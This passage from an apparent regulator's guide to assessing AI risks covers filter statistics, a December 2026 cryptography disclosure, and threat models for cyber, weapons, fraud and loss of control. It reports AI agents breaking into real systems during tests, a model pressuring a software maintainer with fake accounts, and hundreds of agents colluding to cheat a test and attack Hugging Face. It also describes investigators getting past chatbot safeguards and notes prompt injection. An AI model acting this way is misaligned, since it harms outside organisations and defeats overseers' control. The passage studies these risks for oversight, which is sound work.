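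Joinson and colleagues acknowledge that repeated cuts to their list removed technologies such as opto-electronics that might still matter soon, and that the workshops neglected bio-engineering because of who attended. Their records also contain small errors. They give phage therapy, a treatment for infections, as an example of something they dropped, yet it is still on their list of 63, and the report's summary gives the number of selected technologies as 26 instead of 32. Such errors are easy to make when many people handle a list, and a log with one line per item would have caught them.

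The scan's dates for when each technology would become mainstream, which AI tools drafted and the researchers edited, have proved unreliable. Post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, was forecast for 2033–2037, but in December 2026 it already protected about 70% of Britain's internet traffic, according to Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The list also left out AI that finds mathematical flaws in encryption, which became urgent news less than six months after publication. A scan organised by technology can easily miss a new use for a technology already on the list, so a regulator would do better to organise its scan by the steps of an attack.

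Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti describe a smaller Norwegian exercise in *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*. They searched two academic databases for work on AI and cyberattacks from 2020 to 2025 and found 305 records. They kept 127 after reading the titles, 47 after the abstracts and 18 after the full texts. Papers had to be in English, accessible, substantially about AI in cybersecurity, and of good enough quality. The researchers used the results to write three attack scenarios, which they tested in interviews with experts. Two of the papers warned that AI could threaten encryption, but the review discusses them under quantum computing.

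Helgeland and colleagues published their search rules and the number of records at each stage, so others could repeat the search. But academic papers take a long time to appear, and Helgeland and colleagues excluded 178 of the 305 records by title alone. Screening by title is reasonable for a literature review but risky for a regulator, who could miss an important detail in a paper with a dull title.

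### Why most flagged items are false alarms

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 items matter, and that a filter, human or automatic, catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Analysts then receive about 58 items, 9 that matter and about 49 that don't. They don't read the more than 900 rejected items, one of which matters.

Most of the filter's alarms are false because important items are so rare, not because the filter is bad. If 1,000 items arrive every week and a proper check takes an hour, the flagged ones will keep more than one and a half analysts busy, and about five-sixths of that time will go to false alarms. Reducing the false alarms is a better remedy than cutting staff, which a manager may do after concluding that the filter is useless or the analysts too cautious. If the filter wrongly flagged only 1% of unimportant items, the analysts would receive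 about 19 items a week, and nearly half would matter. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would hardly change the workload, but it would usually catch the one important item in ten that the filter now misses, which might be the most important of all.

Spot checks won't reliably find that item. An analyst who read 50 of the rejects at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it. The team could instead exempt some sources from the filter, such as whistleblowers, mandatory reports and the national cyber agency, because few items come from them and missing one would be serious.

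AI makes filtering much less work, because a model can read all 1,000 items in full instead of judging them by their titles. But the same arithmetic applies, and the team still needs to know the filter's error rates. People would have to read about 3,000 items to find 30 important ones to test it on. If the filter caught 27 of those 30, its true catch rate could still plausibly be from about 74% to 97%.

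Running the same model twice is a poor way to check its ratings, because it may make the same mistakes both times. Joinson and colleagues asked Claude to play two coders and rate how strongly each of their themes depended on each research gap. The two sets of ratings agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.953, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A researcher also checked the ratings, which is a better check. The team concluded that its most valuable insights had still come from workshops and surveys.

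If two filters had the same error rates but failed independently, and analysts checked everything that either one flagged, they would catch about 99% of the important items but have about 106 items to check instead of 58. A regulator with time to check the extra items should use models from different developers, which also helps when the news is about one of those developers. An attacker could hide instructions to the model in a web page, so a person should look at anything severe before the team drops it. It might be sensible to let AI find duplicates, translate, summarise and suggest grades, while people decide what to discard.

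### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, but they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries and did not name any algorithm. An electricity regulator has to take this seriously, because network companies use cryptography to prove that a command or software update comes from them.

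OpenAI published the same text on its own site, with the company names in the opposite order, so both versions belong in one log entry. The NSA's warning of 2 December belongs there too, because the companies confirmed that it referred to their discoveries.

Another event looks similar but needs its own entry. On 30 November, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the post-quantum standards that will replace today's encryption. The NCSC did not consider this research a threat to post-quantum cryptography, Woollacott (2026) reports. On 3 December, the US standards body NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results Anthropic had reported, apparently the published ones. An analyst who merged the two events could have concluded that the new standards were broken, when the secret weaknesses are in the old ones.

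The NSA, the NCSC and the two companies are closely connected sources. The companies told the US government, and Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He also said that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use. His statement makes the discovery more credible because the NCSC has cryptographers who could check such a claim, but Martin does not report how it did so. The two companies' separate work might count as independent confirmation if they had found the same weakness, but it is unclear from their statement whether they did.

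A cautious analyst might grade the main claims like this:

| Claim | Source | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cryptography in use has newly found mathematical weaknesses | B | 2 | Two companies with first-hand knowledge, and a British agency that calls the discovery valid |
| The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards | B | 2 | The companies know what they found, but outsiders can't check |
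| There is no immediate threat | B | 3 | Partly depends on what other laboratories and states know |
| RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected | C | 3 | One executive's hint, and a press report that partly points the other way |

The hint about RSA and elliptic curves, two widely used encryption families, came from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using either family was affected. Prince probably knows more than most people, but post-quantum standards replace both families, so he might have given the same advice if only one were weak. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*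 (Bloomingbit, 2026). Both accounts could be true, but neither is firm enough for a regulator to tell companies which equipment to replace first.

The official warnings seemed to conflict but were compatible. The NSA called the discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said jointly that AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. A weakness can be serious in the long run without being usable today, and the joint statement does not rule out an attack that is immediate but narrow. On 3 December, two days before the companies described what they had found, cybersecurity experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, as reported by Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. This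 sequence is one reason for a log to record dates.

Whitehouse was more definite and said there was no immediate threat. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That should reassure bank customers more than an electricity regulator, whose most dangerous adversaries are hostile states.

The companies' own plans may be the best public evidence of urgency. They had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, which asks British organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. The companies know the most about the weaknesses, and they plan to finish more than three years before that deadline. Their earlier date may not mean that the deadline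 is too late, because AI companies are attractive targets and can replace their software faster than a network company can replace equipment in substations.

After all this, an outside regulator still could not establish:

- which algorithms are weak, and whether network companies' equipment depends on them
- how much computing power an attack would need, and whether it would need a quantum computer
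- when the companies made the discoveries
- whether anyone else has made them

In triage the item would score high on novelty. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptography researcher who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Severity is unknown but could be very high. The time left to act is short compared with the life of the equipment. The NSA pointed out that the cryptography used to check a device's built-in software may be hard to update while the device is in service. The regulator can't make Anthropic or OpenAI name the algorithms, but it may be able to require network companies to list where they use cryptography. Making such a list is also the first step in the NSA's advice, and it would be useful whichever algorithms turn out to be weak.

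The analyst would assign the item to a threat model in which a hostile state forges a software update or an engineer's credentials to reach the control machines. The analyst would not yet raise the estimated probability of a blackout by much, because only a small group of people knows what an attack would cost. The analyst would keep the claim about RSA and elliptic curves in the log as unconfirmed. The analyst would move the claim that AI has cracked modern encryption to the record of dropped items, note that no named source has shown a working attack, and reopen the claim if one does.

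## Describing the threats

Analysts can assign a signal to a threat model only if somebody has written one. Most models start as a worry too vague to check. For example, an official at the electricity regulator might fear that AI will let criminals cause blackouts, without specifying which criminals, how they would get in or what AI would do for them.

### Turning a worry into a threat model

The team can make the worry checkable by filling in nine elements:

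| Element | Question | Ransomware against an electricity network company |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who would do it? | A criminal group that rents its ransomware from a developer and shares the proceeds |
| Intent | What do they want? | Money. Some groups would avoid a blackout because it attracts the police |
| Access to AI | Which models can they use? | Commercial services, and open-weight models on rented computers |
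| Steps | What must they do, in order? | Get into the office network, take over a powerful account, reach the control machines, lock them, demand payment |
| Step that AI makes easier | Where does AI change the result? | Mainly the first, because AI can look for weaknesses at many companies at once. Perhaps the third, if agents can find their way around an unfamiliar network |
| Target | What exactly do they attack? | Office computers, and the machines from which engineers control supply |
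| Existing defences | What already stands in the way? | Patching, extra login checks, separate office and control networks, offline backups, engineers who can work equipment by hand |
| Harm | What happens to people? | Hours or days without power for some customers, or slower repairs if only the office computers fail |
| Observable signs | What would analysts see if this became more likely? | Shorter gaps between the publication of a flaw and the first attacks on it, near misses at foreign operators, groups recruiting people who know control equipment |

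An attacker's intent changes the estimate of harm, though it is easy to leave out. A group that wants money may only lock the office computers, so many successful attacks would never reach the power supply. The company might still cut the supply itself. In 2021 the American operator Colonial Pipeline shut down its main fuel pipeline as a precaution after ransomware hit its business computers.

The team should note which answers rest on evidence and which are assumptions. There is good evidence for the step that AI makes easier. In testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Google said that the break-ins it observes most often begin with an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. It expected AI agents to let attackers run many operations cheaply and faster than organisations patch. Google sells security services, but its account fits what the NCSC's chief executive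 expects. It is still an assumption that agents could find their way to a real network company's control machines, and the team needs the companies' engineers to test it.

### How much one easier step matters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into the office network, then a 20% chance of taking over a useful account, a 10% chance of reaching the control machines and a 30% chance of cutting the power from there. Multiplying these gives a 0.3% chance that the whole attack works. If AI raised the chance of getting in from 50% to 90%, the total would less than double, to 0.54%. If AI instead raised the chance of reaching the control machines from 10% to 50%, the total would rise fivefold, to 1.5%. A team that knows only that AI is "good at hacking" can't tell which of these increases to expect.

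AI can also increase the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of causing a blackout, ten attempts have about a 3% chance of causing at least one, and 100 attempts have about a 26% chance. The real figures would be different if the companies shared a weakness, because the attempts would then tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, easy repetition might help attackers more than any improvement in skill, and a regulator can counter it with routine measures such as faster patching.

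### Cyber attacks

AI can help attackers find flaws, write malicious code and compose convincing messages. Agents can now also carry out several stages of an attack with little human input, which GAO describes as an emerging trend in its November 2026 technology assessment. GAO also describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February 2026 and got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. AI seems to have increased the scale of an attack that basic precautions would have stopped.

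Some of the best evidence that AI agents can attack real organisations by themselves comes from tests that went wrong. In incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems during runs of about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person directing them. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, so these cases better indicate what someone could do with a stolen or open-weight model of similar ability than what a customer could do.

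The main uncertainty is how many attacks would not have happened without AI, since most successful attacks still rely on old weaknesses. AI also helps defenders. GAO's assessment lists AI tools that analyse network traffic and find flaws in source code. But if attackers and defenders find a flaw on the same day, the side that can act first has the advantage. A bank may be able to patch its software that night, while an electricity network company may have to wait for a planned outage to update a substation.

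### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

In the usual threat model for these weapons, AI takes the place of an expert colleague. It explains the science, writes a plan and works out why an experiment failed, for someone who lacks the training to do these things alone.

The UK AI Security Institute measured several of these abilities in models released up to October 2025. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored up to about 61% in biology, 60% higher than the experts in relative terms, and their performance in chemistry was catching up.

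AISI then tested models on more practical work. Models first produced feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024, taking seconds instead of the several hours an expert needs. Two AI judges scored the protocols out of ten, with a score below five meaning that at least one essential part was missing. AISI had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, who got 44% in biology. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at giving advice based on photographs, which matters because a novice may not know how to describe a problem in words. Models could find the parts for plasmids (circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering) but still struggled to design them from start to finish.

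These results are about advice, but a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practice. AISI has some evidence on practice from internal studies, in which novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed, but this may be because more determined people both asked more questions and worked more carefully. AISI's published results don't cover the many other steps needed to produce and use a weapon without being caught. They also don't cover radiological and nuclear weapons, for which getting the material is a large part of the difficulty.

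Developers guard against biological misuse better than against most other kinds. AISI's experts took ten minutes to get past these safeguards on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The longer time would discourage a casual user more than a determined group, and it does nothing to prevent misuse of open-weight models.

### GAO's covert test of chatbots

Conventional weapons receive less attention in AI assessments, although they are easier to get. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (18 November 2026) describes a test in which investigators posed as ordinary users and asked chatbots for help with violent attacks. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They picked the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT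 and Gemini) and randomly assigned two to each scenario.

All four AI platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The two in the bomb scenario suggested specific places, dates and times. The other two named particular substations, with one plan based on drones and the other on firearms. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

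GAO labelled the platforms A to D without saying which was which, so a regulator can't use the results against one company. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection, and had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible, acknowledged this but concluded that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous" and that its misuse is a growing risk to the United States.

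The test shows that such plans were available from all four platforms, but not how often, because GAO tested each one only once. It also provides little evidence about uplift. The information GAO obtained wasn't new. The agency claims that AI assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months, but describes no comparison group that planned the same attacks without AI. Its investigators may also have been more skilled or patient than a typical attacker. But authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada have already used AI to plan mass shootings, ABC News reported.

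The result exposes a gap in the electricity regulator's question, which covers only cyber attacks. Someone who damages a substation with a drone could cut power to just as many people, and none of the measures for the office network would help. The team should either write a second threat model for physical attacks or find out who is already covering them.

### Manipulation and fraud

AI produces convincing text, voices and video at very little cost per victim, and it can adapt them to each person. Fraudsters use them to get money or access. For example, a caller who sounds like a senior engineer might persuade a network company's helpdesk to reset a password, which would give a ransomware group the first step in an attack. People also use them for political or social manipulation, to change what others believe or do.

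GAO's technology assessment found that people can use AI to create high-quality phishing messages and deepfakes. The UK AI Security Institute reported that models were becoming more persuasive and that more people were using them to research political issues. More than a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, which could make them easier to influence if someone tampered with the system they trust. People were also giving AI agents more high-stakes jobs, such as transferring assets, so fraudsters may be able to deceive an agent without having to deceive a person.

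An AI system may manipulate people without a human directing it to. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that during a cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though nobody had asked it to involve that person.

The harm from all this is hard to estimate. Someone who changes an answer on a questionnaire after talking to a chatbot may not change their vote, and fraud victims rarely know whether AI wrote the message that deceived them. A regulator might do better to count successful frauds of each type than to try to work out which ones involved AI. If fake calls to helpdesks are succeeding more often, helpdesks need a better way to check callers' identities, whether or not the calls involve AI.

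### Attacks on AI systems and theft of weights

As companies give AI systems more access, the systems themselves become targets. People can trick them into giving biased answers or disclosing business secrets and personal data, as GAO warned in an earlier paper on malicious use. This weakness is hard to remove because generative AI can't easily tell harmless requests from malicious instructions. According to GAO, NIST and others found that nobody can fully secure an AI system.

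By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found at least one attack on every system it tested that worked across many kinds of forbidden request. More capable models weren't much safer. In data from a public competition, capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well systems resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that protection depended mostly on how much effort developers had put into it. A company's use of the latest model therefore gives a regulator little assurance about security.

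The harm a deceived system can do depends on its permissions. If a network company's assistant can only summarise maintenance reports, an attacker might trick it into writing a misleading summary. If it can also approve remote access for contractors, the attacker might get into the control machines. The team can't estimate this threat from tests of the model alone, so it has to ask each company what its AI systems can read and change.

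Another threat is theft of a model's weights, which could let the thief use the model as freely as anyone can use an open-weight one. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against theft when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, although it had not yet determined whether the model was dangerous enough to require them.

There is little public evidence on the theft of AI models. A low number of known cases would be weak evidence that theft is rare, because a company might not notice a theft and the thief would have every reason to keep quiet. It is also unclear how much a thief would gain, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months and someone could get similar abilities legally by waiting. The theft of an unreleased model might matter more, because it could give a hostile state an ability that defenders have not yet prepared for.

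### Loss of control

Developers train agents to complete long tasks, and an agent may pursue a task by means that nobody authorised. The danger grows if agents can also copy themselves, hide what they are doing or work together, because people may then be unable to stop them. The first two elements of the threat model, actor and intent, are hard to apply here because the actor is a system that somebody built for another purpose and its "intent" is inferred from its behaviour.

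The UK AI Security Institute tests models for some of the abilities they would need to escape. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, the success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. Models were best at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto other computers and staying there. They could also hide their abilities in a test when researchers told them to. The institute had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to replicate itself or hide its abilities.

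In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cyber test, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Between 7 and 13 July, the agents used the board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this effort, as Greenblatt (2026) explained. These agents got into the systems that run Hugging Face's service.

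OpenAI's 37-page account of the attack and a 91-page outside analysis both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three people wrote the outside analysis, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third, Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which is very little time to study a multi-day attack by hundreds of agents, but outsiders rarely get this kind of access.

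Anthropic's experience suggests that companies can overlook serious incidents in their own tests until they have a reason to look. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic did an early search of about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, but missed a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

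In October the company described milder cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorted them into four categories. Claude had:

- run commands on someone else's server by using a basic software flaw
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have
- reached data that lay behind a fee or an access token
- got around limits on its tool for reading web pages

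Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local governments. Anthropic told the agencies and briefed the White House. It said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement. But the cases are important because some came from the company's internal use of Claude. Anthropic had said in its earlier investigation that the more serious misbehaviour was unlikely when nobody had told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

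METR counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from a test or invented results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count depends on what companies look for and disclose, so it doesn't measure how often these cases occur.

The main doubt is whether any of this leads to a loss of control that nobody can reverse, the outcome people fear most. People stopped the agents at OpenAI, and as far as investigators could tell from the agents' messages and actions, they were trying to do well on a test. In its own incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Still, hundreds of agents cooperated on something their developer had not authorised. A team that waited for evidence of a hidden long-term goal before taking the threat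 seriously would have been looking for the wrong sign.

### Failures that spread through shared systems

If many organisations depend on the same AI model, one fault can affect all of them at once. The cause could be an attack, a bad update or an outage, so the harm may be unintentional.

An AI system shared by many companies deserves its own threat model because its failure can affect all of them at once. Suppose each of ten network companies has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure in the AI system that helps run its network. If the systems fail independently, the chance that three or more companies fail in the same year is about one in 9,000. If all ten use the same system and it fails everywhere at once, the chance is one in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but recovery is harder when all ten fail together because the companies can't send engineers to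 help each other.

The best evidence of how one fault can affect many organisations comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 raise a similar problem, because many organisations rely on the same few algorithms.

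It is less clear how often AI systems that share a model would fail together. Two companies may use the same model but give it different tools and permissions, so an error that opens a switch at one might only spoil a report at the other. Sharing a model also lets the developer fix a flaw for every customer at once. And a company with its own unusual system might have more failures than one using a popular, well-tested product.

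No single company can see this risk from its own records, but a regulator can ask all of them which models and suppliers they depend on. One of GAO's policy options is to keep a fallback for critical security functions. If the AI system fails, the organisation can switch to rule-based tools or manual procedures. The fallback may fail along with the main system unless it uses different suppliers and equipment, and staff practise with it.

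### Cases that straddle the classes

Many assessments sort harms into misuse, where a person intends the harm, and accidents, where nobody does. Break-ins by AI agents during testing fit neither category well. The agent chose a target and worked for hours to get in, so its actions were deliberate in the ordinary sense, but no person wanted that target attacked.

In the incidents that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026, the evaluators had asked Claude to attack a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. AISI's test of Mythos 5 had similar results under different conditions:

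| Case | What people did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Left the test connected to the internet by mistake | Disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company | Made the same mistake, and gave the fictional target the real company's name | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
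| An internal Anthropic research model broke into outsiders' accounts | Made the same mistake | Checked whether the internet was real, reached the wrong answer, and stopped when it found out |
| Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project | AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, as it normally did then | Went beyond the limits of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the targets as simulated in its written reasoning. In September, it attributed them instead to misalignment, meaning that the model did not behave as its developer intended. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong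 claims about what Claude believed based on what it wrote.

The break-ins were partly an operational failure and partly misalignment. They would not have happened if the evaluators had isolated the tests properly, but a well-behaved model would have stopped despite the poor isolation. The distinction matters to a regulator because an operational failure calls for better test environments, while misalignment calls for changes in how developers train models and decide whether to release them. Training does seem to make a difference. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These figures come from simulations, so the rates in real use could be quite different.

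Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, while UK AISI says that the incident caused no real-world harm. Both statements can be true if the people affected lost only some time, but a database that records harm only as yes or no would leave out part of what happened. According to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, an OpenAI model also took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests, so the problem isn't specific to one company's training.

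The team can record separately who intended what, what went wrong and who suffered, rather than force each case into one class. The electricity regulator and the EU AI Office can then use the same record for different purposes. A network company under attack needs to keep the intruder out, whether it is a criminal's agent or one that strayed from a test, so the electricity regulator can file the case under cyber attacks. The AI Office supervises developers, so it can file the same case under loss of control. The team should also leave room to revise the entry, as Anthropic had to do within two months.

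### How much weight to give extreme harms

There is a good case that assessments pay too much attention to catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, though people disagree about this. The evidence for these harms comes mostly from tests, while fraud and ransomware already hurt people every day. Attention to extremes can also lead to definitions that exclude real cases. California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover a shooting planned with a chatbot and carried out by a person, however many people died, because a person would be in charge throughout and the weapon would be conventional. A small regulator whose only analyst works on pandemics all year will probably learn little and neglect problems it could fix.

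Others think that assessments still give extreme harms too little weight. The UK AI Security Institute argues that catastrophic loss of control deserves close attention because it would be so severe, even though its likelihood is uncertain. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is right, a method that relies on a record of past harm will fail on the threats from which a society can't recover.

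Much of the disagreement is about very small probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate well. An attack that would kill 100,000 people causes an average of ten deaths a year if its annual chance is one in 10,000, which is fewer than many familiar dangers cause. If the chance is one in 100, the average is 1,000. Present evidence doesn't rule out errors of that size, so a ranking by average harm may depend almost entirely on a guess. The two sides also disagree about whether we can learn anything about large incidents from small ones. The break-in at Hugging Face is a warning if similar agents with more ability and access would do similar things on a larger scale, but much less of one if developers can fix the problem by isolating their tests and training models better.

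The events of 2026 strengthen the second side's case on loss of control, since agents did, unprompted, some of the things that sceptics could previously call hypothetical. They strengthen the case on biological weapons less, and the published evidence there still stops well short of an attack. It would be sensible for a regulator with a single sector to list the extreme cases within its remit separately from the common harms, so that neither is overlooked. The electricity regulator can leave pandemics to the health authorities, but a national blackout lasting weeks falls within its remit. It can't say how likely AI makes such a blackout, but it can find out how long network companies would take to restore power without their usual computers.

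## Measuring trends in capability and harm

The ransomware threat model depends heavily on the chance that an attacker already in the office network can reach the control machines. The regulator's question covers the period to the end of 2028, so the team needs to know how quickly AI agents are getting better at steps like this. Tests of successive models show the trend in capability, and counts of real attacks show the trend in harm. In Britain, the two trends moved in opposite directions over the past year.

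### How evaluators build a capability trend

Evaluators find out how long each task in a fixed set takes a skilled person. They then give the same tasks to one model after another, work out what length of task each model can manage, and fit a line through the results.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known version. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six runs at every task. Models usually fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is:

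P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^β has to equal 0.25. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours. Anyone comparing two published horizons should therefore check which success rate each one uses.

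A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

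To estimate the growth rate, the evaluators plot the leading models' horizons against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. If the points lie close to a straight line, growth is exponential and the slope gives the doubling time. AISI estimates the uncertainty of each horizon by recalculating it for 1,000 random samples of its own tasks and runs.

### AISI's published series

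AISI had been testing models since November 2023 but had mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report, published in December 2025, appears to begin the first public series of this kind from any government, and AISI plans regular editions.

Models' scores on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber tests rose at every level of difficulty. The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, meant for someone early in a cybersecurity career, in late 2023 and half of them two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience. The length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025.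 AISI described its eight-month estimate of the doubling time as an upper bound, so it thought the true pace might be faster.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s February 2026 cyber estimate, a doubling time of 4.7 months, uses an 80% success rate and starts from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason step by step. AISI had timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the others. To check whether any one model was driving the result, it left each out in turn and got doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months. AISI also published a figure of about four months, which it calculated from METR's data on software tasks, and people could easily mistake this for the cyber estimate.

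Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a similar estimate using METR's method with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In November 2026, METR updated its own estimate of the doubling time for software to about 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information.

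| Source | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, November 2025 | Cyber | Early 2023 to 2025 | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, from METR's data | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months (4.0 with Claude Mythos Preview) |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
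| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Faisal, on METR's update | Software | Recent models | 3.6 months |

Much of the disagreement between estimates of doubling time comes from the choice of period. Lyptus got doubling times of 9.8 months and 5.7 months from the same tests by starting in different years. A doubling time therefore means little unless the assessment also gives the start date, success rate and type of task.

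### Projecting a time horizon forward

The Government Office for Science, in its scenarios for 2030, quotes METR's time horizon as about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, so the horizon grew by a factor of 180. That is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months or so. The team could project the 12 hours forward at that rate, at AISI's rate of 4.7 months or at its older rate of eight:

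| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 months | 180 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 4.7 months | 70 hours | 410 hours |
| 8 months | 34 hours | 96 hours |

After one year, the answer is either more than a month of full-time work or less than a week. After two years, it is either more than a year's work or about two and a half weeks.

The 12-hour starting point is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the 4-minute figure is right, the lower end implies a doubling every 3.6 months and the upper end one every 2.3 months. Projecting each forward by a year gives a range of about 50 to about 2,400 hours. Because a rate calculated from two points depends completely on those points, evaluators fit a line through many models.

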